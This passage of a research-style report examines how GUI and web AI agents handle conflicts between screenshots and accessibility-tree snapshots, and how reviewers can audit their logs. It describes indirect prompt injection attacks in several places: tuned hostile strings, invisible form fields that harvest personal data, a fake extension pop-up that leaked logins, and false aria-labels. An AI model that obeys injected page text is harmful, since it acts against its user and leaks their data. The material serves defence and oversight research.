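| OS-Atlas-7B | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.55 | 0.51 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.69 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.61 | 0.57 | not tested | not tested |

On edited web text, the gap ranged from 0.30 to 0.75, although the models could read about 90% of the texts from the image. The researchers also showed the four open models a close-up of each element. When they counted only the cases that a model read correctly in the close-up, its gap changed by at most 0.06.

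The edited cases were clear to people. Two people answered 120 of them, given both the screenshot and the snapshot. They chose the screen's value about 95% of the time and the snapshot's value 3% of the time. Some of the times they chose the snapshot's value involved near-synonyms, such as "Profile" and "Profile menu". When people could not read small text, they usually said so. The models, by contrast, read legible text on the screen and then gave the snapshot's value.

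The models seem to copy the one conflicting value from the snapshot. When the researchers blanked out Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal input for just that value, the model switched to the screen's value in 63% of the cases where it had followed the snapshot. Blanking out the same amount of randomly chosen snapshot text changed its answer in only 3%.

GPT-5.4's rate also depended heavily on the prompt. Putting the screenshot before the snapshot lowered its structure-following rate on web text from 0.55 to 0.24. Telling the model that the screenshot was the authoritative source lowered it to 0.10. The table's rates therefore apply to a neutral prompt, and a product built on the same model could do much better or worse.

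Conflicts about icons gave different results. When an Android screenshot showed an icon and the snapshot described it as a text label, five of the seven models followed the screen in 80% to 98% of cases. The two exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, and OS-Atlas, whose developers had trained it to act on lists of interface elements.

Relying on the snapshot is sensible when the screen is hard to read. In 180 further cases, the researchers blurred the relevant part of the screenshot and left the snapshot correct. Two models scored 54% and 59% from the blurred image, close to guessing, but 95% and 100% with the snapshot. They would lose this benefit if they ignored snapshots altogether.

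### What the crawl of 38 sites counted

To find differences that nobody had planted, the researchers ran a crawler on 38 live websites. It loaded each page in a browser, saved the page's structure and took a screenshot. It found 225 differences of three kinds:

- **55 `aria-label` differences.** The element's `aria-label` does not contain its visible text, and the visible text does not contain the `aria-label`.
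- **105 `title` differences.** The same is true of the element's `title` attribute and its visible text.
- **65 stale values.** The crawler saved the structure, waited for a fixed time and then took the screenshot. By then, the text of a clock, counter or price ticker had changed.

These numbers are counts of examples. The 55 `aria-label` differences come to about 1.4 per site, but the researchers do not report how many labelled elements the crawler examined, so the rate per element is unknown. It would be one in ten if the crawler examined 550 elements and one in a thousand if it examined 55,000. The crawler also skipped very short texts, and a longer wait would probably have produced more stale values.

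The categories also differ from the WCAG rule on names and labels. A button that shows "Delete account" and has the `aria-label` "Delete" breaks the rule, but the crawler would not count it because one text contains the other. The 105 `title` differences may include few wrong names, since a `title` rarely supplies the name of a button or link that has text. So the crawl does not provide a web-wide mismatch rate, which the accessibility surveys also lack.

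The researchers scored the 182 of 225 cases in which both annotators could confirm the text on the screen. These were 48 `aria-label` differences, 92 `title` differences and 42 stale values. The structure-following rate was at most 0.05 for `aria-label` and 0.08 for `title`, but ranged from 0.38 to 0.88 for stale values.

The low `aria-label` rates are less precise than they look. The highest, 0.05, comes from two answers out of 43. If those 43 cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15.

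### Why old values mislead more than descriptive names

An `aria-label` that describes a control does not usually contradict the text on it. A button can show "Edit" and have the name "Change John Doe's details", and both are accurate. If a model has to output the words the button shows, the name is little evidence against the screenshot.

The model may use an old value from the snapshot instead of the current one in the screenshot. If the snapshot has a share price of 41.20 and the screenshot has 41.35, both are plausible answers to the same question. Nothing in the snapshot marks its figure as a few seconds old, and the model can copy that figure without interpreting an image.

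Research on photographs and documents supports this explanation. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small models an image and a passage of text that supported different answers. They could predict the models' choices fairly well with this formula:

s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π

Here s is the model's overall preference, and the model chooses the text's answer if s is above zero. e_T and e_V are the strengths of the evidence from the text and the image. Each is negative when that evidence favours the image's answer. The weights β_T and β_V measure how much the model relies on each source, and π is its preference before it sees either.

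On clear inputs, the text supplied evidence 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image did, because the text stated its answer and the image needed interpretation. A model can therefore favour the text's answer even when it gives images more weight. In one set of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B gave text 0.675 times the weight it gave images, but the text evidence was 2.88 times as strong, so the text contributed about 1.9 times as much as the image (0.675 × 2.88).

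Barua and colleagues did not test interfaces, so applying their formula to snapshots is an inference. A stale price would be strong evidence for the wrong answer, and a descriptive `aria-label` would be weak evidence of the words on a button.

An earlier paper, *Words or Vision* (2025), described a "blind faith in text" and found it stronger in open models than in proprietary ones. The snapshot experiment does not show such a clear divide, since GPT-4o's gap of 0.69 is larger than the gaps of two of the four open models.

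The low rate for `aria-label` differences may not apply when the `aria-label` is outdated, such as "Pause" on a download button that now reads "Resume". That name is more like a stale price than a description, so models might well copy it. The researchers do not report results for such labels separately.

Old entries can also make a model report something that is no longer on the screen. Of the 114 Android entries that were definitely absent, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported 99% as visible, InternVL3-8B 94% and OS-Atlas 75%. Qwen3-VL-30B reported only 19% as visible, although it was among the worst models on web text.

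### From wrong answers to wrong clicks

The researchers then had models click on elements in AndroidWorld, which runs ordinary Android apps, and MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks. The models received a screenshot and a list of elements with their texts and positions. In the test condition, the researchers swapped the target's text in the list with another element's, but left the screenshot and positions unchanged.

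If a screen has a "Save" button and a "Delete" button, the entry at the position of the "Delete" button has the text "Save" after the swap. An agent told to click "Save" may choose that entry and press "Delete". Its log would then show that it clicked "Save", as the user asked.

Three open models chose the element with the swapped text in 80% to 100% of cases. When the sources agreed, the models clicked the wrong element at most 5% of the time. The researchers also carried out some of the wrong taps in the Android apps. In 25 of the 36 cases they could check, the tap opened the wrong page.

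The results depended strongly on how the model had to specify its target. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same 256 Android cases in four formats, and also tested it on lists with an added entry for an element that was not on the screen:

| How the model specifies the target | Follows the swapped text | Clicks wrongly when the sources agree | Acts on an entry with no visible counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
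| Screen coordinate | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Element identifier | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Number in the list | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Text label | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Playwright MCP's element references, such as `e12`, are closest to the element identifiers in the table. To use one, a model has to find the right line in the snapshot, which is easiest to do from the line's text. To act on the screenshot instead, the model would have to work out which line matches the position of the button it sees.

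Qwen2.5-VL-7B was less likely to follow the swapped text when it gave coordinates, but it was also much less accurate, clicking the wrong place in 43% of cases even when the sources agreed. Two models trained to give coordinates, UGround and Aguvis, did better. They followed the swapped text in only 2% to 7% of cases and were right 77% to 94% of the time when the sources agreed.

Coordinates gave little protection against entries with no visible counterpart, which a hostile site could add. This is probably because the list includes a position for each entry, so a model can copy the coordinates of an entry that isn't visible on the screen.

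A model's statement about the screen is only partial evidence of what it will click. In 120 web cases, the researchers compared GPT-5.4's answers about the screen with its clicks on the swapped lists. It clicked the wrong element in 65% of the cases where its answer followed the snapshot, and in 26% of those where its answer followed the screen. In most of the remaining cases, it reported that it could not find the element. Even when a log describes the screen accurately, a reviewer should still check which element the tool clicked.

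### Recovery after a wrong first click

In longer MiniWoB++ tasks, the researchers swapped the texts only at the first step and gave the models correct lists from then on. Each of three open models attempted 62 tasks of up to six clicks. With correct lists throughout, the models completed 77% to 86% of the tasks.

After a wrong first click, models still completed 41% to 63% of the tasks that needed only one click, but at most 3% of those that needed two or more.

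The low figure is probably due in part to the tasks. Most involved clicking buttons in a set order, opening branches of a menu or searching through tabs, and the researchers suggest that a wrong click can leave the agent with no way back. On many real websites, an agent that opens the wrong page can go back, so it may recover more often. It would be less likely to recover after confirming an order or deleting a file.

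### Three remedies

The researchers compared three remedies with an unprotected agent, using the same click tasks and four open models:

- **A prompt** told the model to give the screenshot priority over the list.
- **A certificate check** cropped the screenshot to the element that the model had chosen and asked the model whether it showed the target. If it did not, the check blocked the click.
- **A consistency gate** began with the same check. If the chosen element failed, the gate went through the other elements on the screen until it found one that looked right, and clicked that instead.

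The table gives the range across the four models on MiniWoB++ when the researchers swapped the texts.

| Remedy | Follows the swapped text | Fails to click the right element | Blocked clicks | Extra model queries per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93–0.98 | 0.96–1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt | 0.92–0.97 | 0.95–1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Certificate check | 0.22–0.38 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.59–0.77 | 1 |
| Consistency gate | 0.28–0.43 | 0.56–0.75 | 0 | 1.8–2.0 |

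Prompting the open models to trust the screenshot had almost no effect, although a similar instruction had worked well when GPT-5.4 only had to say what was on the screen. The open models still had to choose from a list with the wrong texts, so the instruction didn't help them pick an entry.

The certificate check prevented most of the wrong clicks but did not help the agent find the right element. Refusing to click may be the best choice before a payment, but it leaves an ordinary task unfinished. The check also blocked some correct clicks. On Android screens, it raised the error rate to as much as 48% when the screenshot and the list agreed.

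The consistency gate was the only remedy that reduced both kinds of failure, but the agents still failed to click the right element in more than half of cases. It worked less well on crowded Android screens, where 68% to 94% of clicks failed and each click needed 3.3 to 5.5 extra queries. The gate also relies on the positions in the list, so it would not help if they were wrong.

When the researchers instead added an outdated entry to the MiniWoB++ lists, the certificate check stopped every click on it. The gate reduced such clicks from 69–95% to 3–7%.

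The checks could also help a reviewer. If the operator saved the cropped images, the reviewer could compare them with the recorded names instead of relying on the model's verdict.

### Pages that change after the snapshot

The experiment's stale cases need only a short delay between the snapshot and the screenshot. The delay before the click is usually longer because the model has to choose an action, and the snapshot and screenshot can both become out of date in that time.

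*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents on pages that change while the agent is choosing. In one case, a user asks for a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent sees a price of $500, which rises to $700 before the agent clicks the button.

Seven of the ten agents failed in all 14 cases, which included five real websites. The other three select elements through the page's structure instead of by coordinates. They handled all five cases in which the layout changed, such as when a pop-up covered the link they wanted, but failed in the nine cases where a value changed or a time limit expired. A reference to a button still works if the button moves, but the agent can't use it to detect that the price beside the button has gone up.

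A log of the ticket purchase could contain a click on the correct button and a snapshot showing a price of $500. Both records would be accurate, but the agent would have agreed to pay $700. A stale snapshot can therefore mislead a reviewer even if every accessible name on the page matches its label.

As in the experiment with swapped texts, a warning in the prompt did not help. Jiang and colleagues then had the browser record changes to the page while the agent was choosing, and cancel the click if it found any. This prevented every failure in ten runs of each case and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click. A harmless change, such as a new advertisement, can also stop the agent.

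These change records could also help a reviewer, because they include changes to text and to ARIA attributes. If a button's text changed from "Pause" to "Resume" but the records contain no change to its `aria-label`, the reviewer has good reason to suspect that the accessible name is stale.

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar check for agents that use screenshots. The software takes a new screenshot just before each click and cancels the click if the screen has changed in a way normal animation does not explain.

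*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested that check on 100 desktop tasks with MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a newer model than those in the July experiment. Without the check, about 17% of the agent's actions were invalid by the time they took effect because the screen had changed. The check reduced this to 12%, and a small second model that continuously monitored the screen reduced it to 8%.

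On 49 web tasks with changing pages, the pre-click check lowered the agent's success rate from 39.5% to 33.3%, partly because comparing pixels cannot distinguish a harmless refresh from one that makes the click wrong. With the second model as a monitor, the rate was 44.2%, but results varied by several percentage points from run to run.

Taking a new screenshot and asking the model again can also fail. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, had Qwen3.8-27B click a moving balloon. At 2 pixels per second, its original click always hit. When the software asked the model again after each movement, every click missed because the balloon moved on while the model was choosing. At 4 pixels per second, the original click always missed, but it always hit if the software updated the click position just before clicking.

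Chen and Wang distinguish four times in each step: when the screen changes, when the agent receives a new view of it, when the agent can no longer alter its action, and when the program receives the action. A reviewer cannot tell from a log with only one time per step whether the agent overlooked a change or could not have known about it. Recording the time of each snapshot and click would at least show how old the agent's information was.

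### Limits and newer models

The results for stale snapshots are based on 42 cases from 11 sites. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate is 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound is 0.25. InternVL3-8B's rate is 0.88, with a lower bound of 0.75. These intervals treat the cases as independent, but there are about four cases per site, perhaps often from the same ticker or clock, so the real uncertainty is greater. The evidence that stale values mislead these models is fairly strong, but the exact rates are not reliable.

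The click tests used simple tasks in which the researchers had deliberately swapped the texts. The failure rates of over 90% show what tends to happen when the text in the list belongs to another control, not how often agents fail on ordinary sites.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer models. GPT-5.4, the most capable model in it, is no longer among the strongest. It is unclear from the existing results whether newer models would do better. GPT-5.4 had a smaller gap on web text than the older GPT-4o, but Qwen3-VL-30B had a much larger gap than the smaller and older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Su and colleagues, and Chen and Wang, tested newer models, but their tests concerned timing, not conflicts between a screenshot and a snapshot.

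The findings also apply only to some agents. The main tests in *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use computers, provide only screenshots, so an agent in those tests cannot follow the tree. An agent that works only from Playwright MCP's text snapshots never sees the screen. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the altered snapshots of web pages without the screenshots, it answered with the snapshot's value 94% of the time.

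Other tools give the agent both the accessibility tree and a screenshot. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) describes CUA Driver, a tool for operating desktop programs that returns both by default. The experiment is most relevant to agents that use such tools, because they may have the correct label in the screenshot and still act on the wrong one in the tree.

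## Names written to deceive an agent

In the click tests described above, the researchers gave one control's text to another to see whether models would click the wrong one. A site's owner could do the same to real visitors by using a single `aria-label` to create a false label, a name that makes a control look like a different one. For example, a button that shows "Delete account" could be named "Save draft".

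A page's author can also embed instructions to the agent in the accessibility tree. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instructions reach the model through a page rather than from its user.

False labels and embedded instructions leave different traces in a log. If a false label deceives the agent, the log reads "clicked 'Save draft'" although the agent deleted the account, and the entry looks normal. If the agent follows an embedded instruction, every recorded name may be correct. The log reads "clicked 'Delete account'", and the reviewer has to find out why the agent deleted the account when the user had asked for something else. The snapshot probably shows why, if the operator saved it.

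Most published work tests adversarial instructions rather than false labels. *LoginTrap* (2026), a paper on phishing attacks against web agents, says that earlier attacks used page text, HTML and accessibility trees to insert such instructions. The best evidence on false labels is still the swapped-text experiment in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026), but the researchers edited the models' input directly instead of building a hostile page.

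### An attack through the accessibility tree

Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, tested embedded instructions on an agent that reads the accessibility tree. The attacker in their study is anyone who controls part of a page's content, such as the site's owner, an advertising broker, a commenter or the maker of a browser extension.

The agent was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, running in Browser Gym, a framework that connects language models to a browser. At each step, the model received the user's goal, the page's accessibility tree and a list of possible actions. The hostile text was not an ordinary sentence but a string that the researchers had tuned to this model. They chose a different outcome for each of five real sites:

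| Site | What the hostile text made the agent do |
|---|---|
| Chess.com | Refuse the task, with a message about cheating |
| A game about binary numbers | Click a link to a blog |
| A brewery tour company | Click a banner advertisement |
| Norway's mission to the United Nations | Click a link to the mission's Twitter page |
| Google Translate | Close the tab |

In the targeted version of the attack, the text had to work for one instruction on one site, and the researchers report that they could consistently find such text. In a more general version, the same text had to work on a given site whatever the user asked for. They tested each site's text with 200 different instructions, and it succeeded at least 83% of the time on every site, with the lowest rate on the brewery tour company's site.

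The researchers also tried to make one text work across sites. To copies of login pages, they added a pop-up that represented a malicious browser extension and was meant to send the user's login details to an outsider. The agent gave away both the username and the password on seven of the eight pages they had used to tune the text. On 11 other login pages, it gave away both on three and at least one on six.

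The success rate therefore fell sharply on pages the attacker had not prepared for. Eleven pages are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If they were a random sample of login pages, the true rate for leaking at least one detail could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 83%.

The texts did not work on two other small models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They also failed more often when the user's instruction had one obvious action, such as clicking the site's logo to return to the home page. The study is good evidence that text in the accessibility tree can take control of an agent, but its success rates come from one small model that much stronger models have since replaced.

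It is less clear how far the study concerns accessible names. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, say the hostile text was in `aria-label` attributes, but Johnson and colleagues themselves mention links' addresses, transparent text and hidden elements. In either case, the attack did not rename the control the agent clicked. On the game site, a log would contain the blog link's real name. A reviewer who checked that name against the screen would find that it matched but still not know why the agent had opened a blog.

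### An invisible copy of a form field

*EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the closest published test of a false label written by an attacker. The attacker adds an invisible copy of a form field to a page, with an `aria-label` that falsely presents it as the right place for the user's details. The study does not cover visible controls with the wrong name.

Liao and colleagues tested this on 177 steps from tasks on real websites, such as entering a recipient's name. Their agent, SeeAct, ran on GPT-4V or one of two open models. In the setting that worked best for the attacker, the agent typed the user's personal detail into the false field in up to 70% of steps.

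The attack succeeded much less often when it tried to obtain the user's whole request. SeeAct first decides what to do from the screenshot alone, then uses the page's HTML to choose an element. An invisible field cannot influence the first decision, and the success rate was 0%. When the researchers made the field faintly visible, the rate rose to 16% with GPT-4V.

A successful attack would be hard to detect from the log, which would show the agent typing the recipient's name into a field for that name and then continuing its task. A reviewer would have to notice that the snapshot contained two such fields and the screenshot only one. In the experiment, the false field disappeared after use, so a snapshot from the next step would not contain it.

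Phone apps have a similar problem. In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that content that agents register but users overlook can often divert an agent from its task.

### Whether adding a screenshot helps

An obvious defence is to give the agent a screenshot as well as the tree. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a small comparison of agents with and without screenshots. The benchmark places persuasive text, with a button or link, on copies of six popular sites, and an attack succeeds if the agent clicks the button or link. Across six models that read only the tree, 25% of attacks succeeded, with rates ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

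For the comparison, the researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on a copy of Google Calendar. With the tree alone, 9 of 104 attacks succeeded (8.7%). With the tree and a screenshot, 11 of 105 did (10.5%). The difference is not statistically significant.

This result leaves open whether screenshots make a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the rate of successful attacks runs from about 6 percentage points lower with a screenshot to about 10 points higher. The results are consistent with a screenshot either halving the rate or doubling it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving, the researchers would have needed about 500 runs of each type. With about 105, the chance was roughly one in four.

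The runs probably also reused the same three calendar tasks, which makes the real uncertainty larger. The agent did badly in general, completing its ordinary task in only 13 of the runs without screenshots and 9 of those with them.

A larger test with the same design would still not answer the question for accessible names. Korgul and colleagues put the hostile text in ordinary page fields, such as an event's location, where a person could read it too, so the screenshot showed the same text as the accessibility tree. The comparison included no cases in which a button had a false accessible name and the screenshot showed a different label.

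Their results for buttons and links bear more directly on what an agent learns from the accessibility tree. In a controlled test on a copy of Gmail, Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked in 46% of runs when the hostile text came with a button and in 6% when it came with a link. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 66% and 9%. A control's role can apparently greatly affect whether an agent clicks, and a page's author chooses the role as freely as the name.

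The models' explanations were not always useful for working out what had happened. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote that it had to accept some terms before reading a restaurant's reviews, then clicked. A reviewer could recognise the deception from that explanation. In another run, GPT-5 clicked without giving a reason.

### Cases on live sites

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company found in 2026. One site posed as the documentation for a Python library and contained instructions for AI agents to pay for a licence key. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for agents to treat it as DeBank's official site.

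Both campaigns put instructions in page text hidden by a style sheet, and false claims in structured metadata, which sites normally provide for search engines. Zscaler does not report that either campaign used accessible names. It tested 26 models on each site, with no real money at risk. Four models made the payment. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted the imitation of DeBank as genuine in some conditions, but no model did so when it also had the real site to compare.

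Other reports of live cases describe much the same methods. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that about a fifth of the instructions it detected were in HTML attributes. Its example is the custom `data-` attribute, which does not affect a control's name. One of the ten cases in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* involves what Sewani calls "accessibility attribute abuse". It uses `aria-hidden`, which removes text from the accessibility tree, so an agent that reads only the browser's tree should never receive that instruction.

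The largest survey, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), covered 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers, and confirmed 15,387 embedded instructions on 11,722 pages. About 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers never display, such as code comments. Many were not attacks on users, since site owners also use such text to keep their data from AI companies or to detect bots.

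A few of these instructions may have been accessible names. Fifty were inside links, which normally take their names from the text they contain, and some were in the `alt` text of images. The table shows which of the reported hiding places contribute to the accessibility tree under W3C's rules.

| Where the instruction was | Reported by | In the browser's accessibility tree? |
|---|---|---|
| Text positioned off the screen | Zscaler; Unit 42 | Yes |
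| Text inside a link | Khodayari and colleagues | Yes, usually as the link's name |
| An image's `alt` text | Khodayari and colleagues | Yes, usually as the image's name |
| Text with `display:none` | Sewani; Unit 42 | No, unless a label refers to it |
| Text with `aria-hidden` | Sewani | No, unless a label refers to it |
| Custom `data-` attributes | Unit 42; Khodayari and colleagues | No |
| Comments and structured metadata | Zscaler (metadata); Khodayari and colleagues | No |

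Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained 100 of these instructions. The models obeyed in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received a Playwright snapshot. The researchers think the structure of a snapshot helps a model recognise text that does not belong. The rate may also be lower because some hidden text never reaches the snapshot. The test involved only summaries, so it does not show how often an agent would click something.

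None of these reports describes a false label on a visible control. That is weak evidence that such labels are rare, because the searches were very unlikely to find one. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases typical of embedded instructions, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, and a search of that kind would miss an ordinary label like "Save draft".

### Why hostile text resembles ordinary accessibility practice

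Text that is in the accessibility tree but not on the screen is a standard aid for blind users. Many of them move through a page by listing its links or buttons. *Contextual Associations Between Webpage Elements for Web Accessibility* (2026) points out that they then hear each name without the surrounding content that makes it clear to a sighted person. Web developers therefore add hidden words to the name, as in "Edit John Doe".

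Some legitimate hidden text consists of instructions. Many pages begin with an off-screen link named "Skip to main content", and a menu may have a hidden hint to use the arrow keys. A filter that deleted every hidden command would delete these too. Deleting only text with suspicious wording would preserve them, but it would also leave in place a false label made of ordinary words.

*The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a defence that compares a page's structure with its displayed style to find text that people cannot see. The comparison can show that text is hidden, but not why. The defence would probably also miss a false `aria-label` on a visible button, because it examines the style of the page's text and an `aria-label` is an attribute, not part of that text.

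An alarm that flagged every page with an `aria-label` would be impractical for finding embedded instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found such instructions on about 8 of every million pages in their main sample, while HTTP Archive found an `aria-label` on about 70% of pages. If both rates held for the same set of pages, the alarm would flag more than 80,000 pages for each one with a known instruction. Most of the known instructions are also not in an `aria-label`.

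Seip and colleagues filter text by who could have written it rather than by whether it is hidden. Their system shows the agent's main model only the parts of the screen that outsiders cannot change, so a hostile comment or product review does not reach it. But the system assumes that the operators of approved sites are honest, and the operator normally writes a site's button names.

### Checking a false label against the screen

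A false accessible name on a visible control is easier to check than hidden text. If a snapshot has a button named "Save draft", a reviewer can find that button in the screenshot and see that it is labelled "Delete account", without having to judge the author's motives or recognise suspicious wording. For an off-screen sentence, the screenshot can only show that the text was not visible, which is also true of harmless text such as "Skip to main content".

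Comparing an accessible name with its visible label requires a screenshot from the agent's own session, taken just before the click. A reviewer who opens the site a week later may see a corrected page, or one the site shows only to people. A person or a program also has to compare what the two texts mean, because a name can contain every word of the label and add something false.

Comparing the screenshot with the snapshot is a weaker check for an icon, because an icon has no words to compare. The check fails completely if the visible label is also false. If a button's visible label and accessible name are both "Save draft" but the button deletes the account, the screenshot and the snapshot agree, and only the next page or the account itself can reveal what happened. A false visible label also deceives sighted visitors, who may complain. If only the accessible name is false, only agents and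 people who use assistive technology get the wrong text, so the site's owner can expect fewer complaints.

A confirmed difference between the name and the visible label does not prove deceit, because a developer who copies a button without updating its `aria-label` produces the same record. Asking who gains from the error can help. Nobody profits when a link that reads "Apply now" has the name "PDF", but the seller profits when a button that reads "Start paid plan" has the name "Continue for free". Even then, the name could be left over from an earlier offer, and an archived copy of the page may show whether the button once read "Continue for free".

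## Reviewing a recorded purchase when the name and the label differ

In this invented example, a shopper asks an AI agent to buy a steel kettle from an online shop. The agent reports that it has finished, and its log contains the line `clicked button "Buy kettle"`. A reviewer who wants to know whether the agent did its job has three separate questions to answer:

- What name did the agent receive for the button?
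- What would a person have seen on the button?
- What did the click do?

The log line is good evidence of the name the agent received, provided that the tool copied the name from the snapshot and the model did not write it. It is weaker evidence of the visible label. It is almost no evidence of what the click did, because a button with this name could add the kettle to a basket, open a payment page or immediately charge a saved card.

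### A fuller name

Suppose the button showed only "Buy", and the shop had named it "Buy kettle" to help blind customers. A reviewer who searched the screenshot for "Buy kettle" would find only buttons that read "Buy", and could wrongly conclude that the agent had made up the name.

The reviewer could also wrongly clear the agent. If the shop had copied the kettle's button to the toaster's page without changing its accessible name, the log would still show "Buy kettle", but the order confirmation would list a toaster. The agent would share the blame if its snapshot included the heading "Two-slice toaster", because it would have had enough information to notice the error.

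### A stale name

Now suppose the shopper told the agent to fill in the checkout form but stop before paying. The checkout has the same button on every page. On the last page, the button's visible text changes from "Continue" to "Pay $34.99", but its `aria-label` is still "Continue". The log records two clicks on "Continue", and the shop charges the card.

A reviewer who reads only the log may clear the agent and accuse the shop of charging without consent, while one who looks only at the last screenshot may conclude that the agent saw "Pay $34.99" and ignored its instructions. Which conclusion is closer to the truth depends on what the agent received. If it received only the button's accessible name, it had no warning from the button. If it received a screenshot, or a snapshot that included the button's inner text, it had the correct label and should have stopped.

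The log could look the same with a correct accessible name if the page changed between the snapshot and the click. A snapshot taken just after the change would distinguish the two cases. It would still show "Continue" if the `aria-label` was stale, and "Pay $34.99" if only the earlier snapshot was out of date.

Even the visible label doesn't prove that the shopper paid, since the bank may have declined the card. The reviewer needs the order record or the card statement.

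### A false name

The shop also sells a delivery subscription for $12 a month. The shopper asks the agent to start the free trial and not to pay for anything.

If the screen shows "Start free trial" but the button's name is "Start paid plan", the log will make it look as if the agent disobeyed. The subscription record may nevertheless show a free trial, matching the visible label. An agent that had a screenshot may have been right to rely on that label. An agent that had only the name got the right result by luck and still decided badly, because it had every reason to think the button would cost money.

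In the reverse case, the screen shows "Start paid plan" and the accessible name is "Start free trial". The log shows nothing wrong, so a reviewer may clear the agent but miss that the shop deceived it. A reviewer who has only the screenshot may blame the agent, even though it never received the words "paid plan".

The name and the label can also both be partly true. The click may have started a free trial that automatically becomes a $12-a-month plan unless the shopper cancels. Only the subscription's terms and the billing record would show when the first charge is due.

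| Name in the log | Label on the screen | Likely mistake from the log alone | Record that shows what the click did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy kettle | Buy | Clearing the agent when it bought a toaster | Order confirmation |
| Continue | Pay $34.99 | Clearing the agent without asking whether it saw the label | Order record or card statement |
| Start paid plan | Start free trial | Blaming the agent for a free trial | Subscription record |
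| Start free trial | Start paid plan | Overlooking the shop's false name | Subscription record |

### What the log needs to contain

A few saved facts would expose most of these differences:

- the button's accessible name, and whether it came from an `aria-label`, the button's content or another source;
- the text visible on the button at the time of the click;
- the times of the snapshot, the screenshot and the click.

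The operator should also record which of these the model received, because the reviewer can't otherwise judge its decision.

Some agents' designs make this evidence easy to lose. To save money, Vardanyan's browser agent keeps only the latest snapshot in the model's context and replaces older steps with short summaries that the model writes. An operator who saves only that context will have the agent's report that it completed the order, but no copy of the page where it did so. Writing each snapshot to disk before the agent discards it prevents this loss.

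The same agent includes a snapshot number in each element reference, which would help a reviewer. For example, `1:10` is element 10 in snapshot 1. Once there is a newer snapshot, the tool rejects clicks that use the old reference. This prevents the agent from clicking "Delete" because an earlier snapshot had "Cancel" under the same number, but it doesn't help with a stale `aria-label`.

The screenshot must come directly from the display. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which tampered agent software swaps the images of two buttons in the screenshot before the model receives it. The model chooses "Acknowledge Alert", but the click lands on "Admin: Reset Credentials". If the log has only the altered screenshot and the click's coordinates, the click appears to land on "Acknowledge Alert". A second screenshot that the agent's software can't change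 would reveal the swap.

The reviewer also needs to see these records together. In *CUADebug* (2026), a study of why computer-use agents fail, six trained researchers used a display that combined screenshots, click markers, accessibility-tree text and the agent's reasoning. Their evidence included conflicts between what the agent intended and what then appeared on the screen. In the kettle example, the conflict would be between the agent's intention to continue and the page that followed, which read "Thank you for your payment".

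### An automatic check and its 1,200 flags

If a log has both the name and the visible text, a program can apply W3C's label-in-name test to every click and flag those where the label's words do not appear together in the name. It would flag the button that reads "Pay $34.99" but is named "Continue", and both versions of the false subscription button. It would pass the button that reads "Buy" and is named "Buy kettle", even on the toaster's page.

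The number of harmless flags is a serious problem. Suppose an operator has 1,000 sessions of 60 clicks each, and 2% of the clicks are on buttons with a harmless mismatch, such as "Log in" for "Sign in". The program will produce 1,000 × 60 × 0.02 = 1,200 harmless flags. If it also flags a single deceptive click, the reviewer has to find it among 1,201 flags.

At one minute per flag, reading them all takes about 20 hours. A reviewer who reads them in random order and stops after five hours has a 25% chance of reaching the deceptive one. Looking only at sessions with a flag hardly helps, because about 70% of sessions (1 − 0.98⁶⁰) will have at least one if the mismatches occur independently.

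The 2% is an assumption. The rough range of 0.35% to 3.5% per control, estimated earlier from Irish inspections, would give between 210 and 2,100 flags if agents clicked all controls equally often.

Many flags will be repeats, because agents visit the same sites. If the 1,200 harmless flags come from 150 combinations of site, name and label, the reviewer can judge each combination once. The program should not group flags by button alone, because a button's name may be correct until its label changes.

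### How well people review agents' work

A reviewer may open the right record and still miss the problem. No published study seems to have tested how well people review logs with wrong accessible names, but several have tested how well people check agents' work in general.

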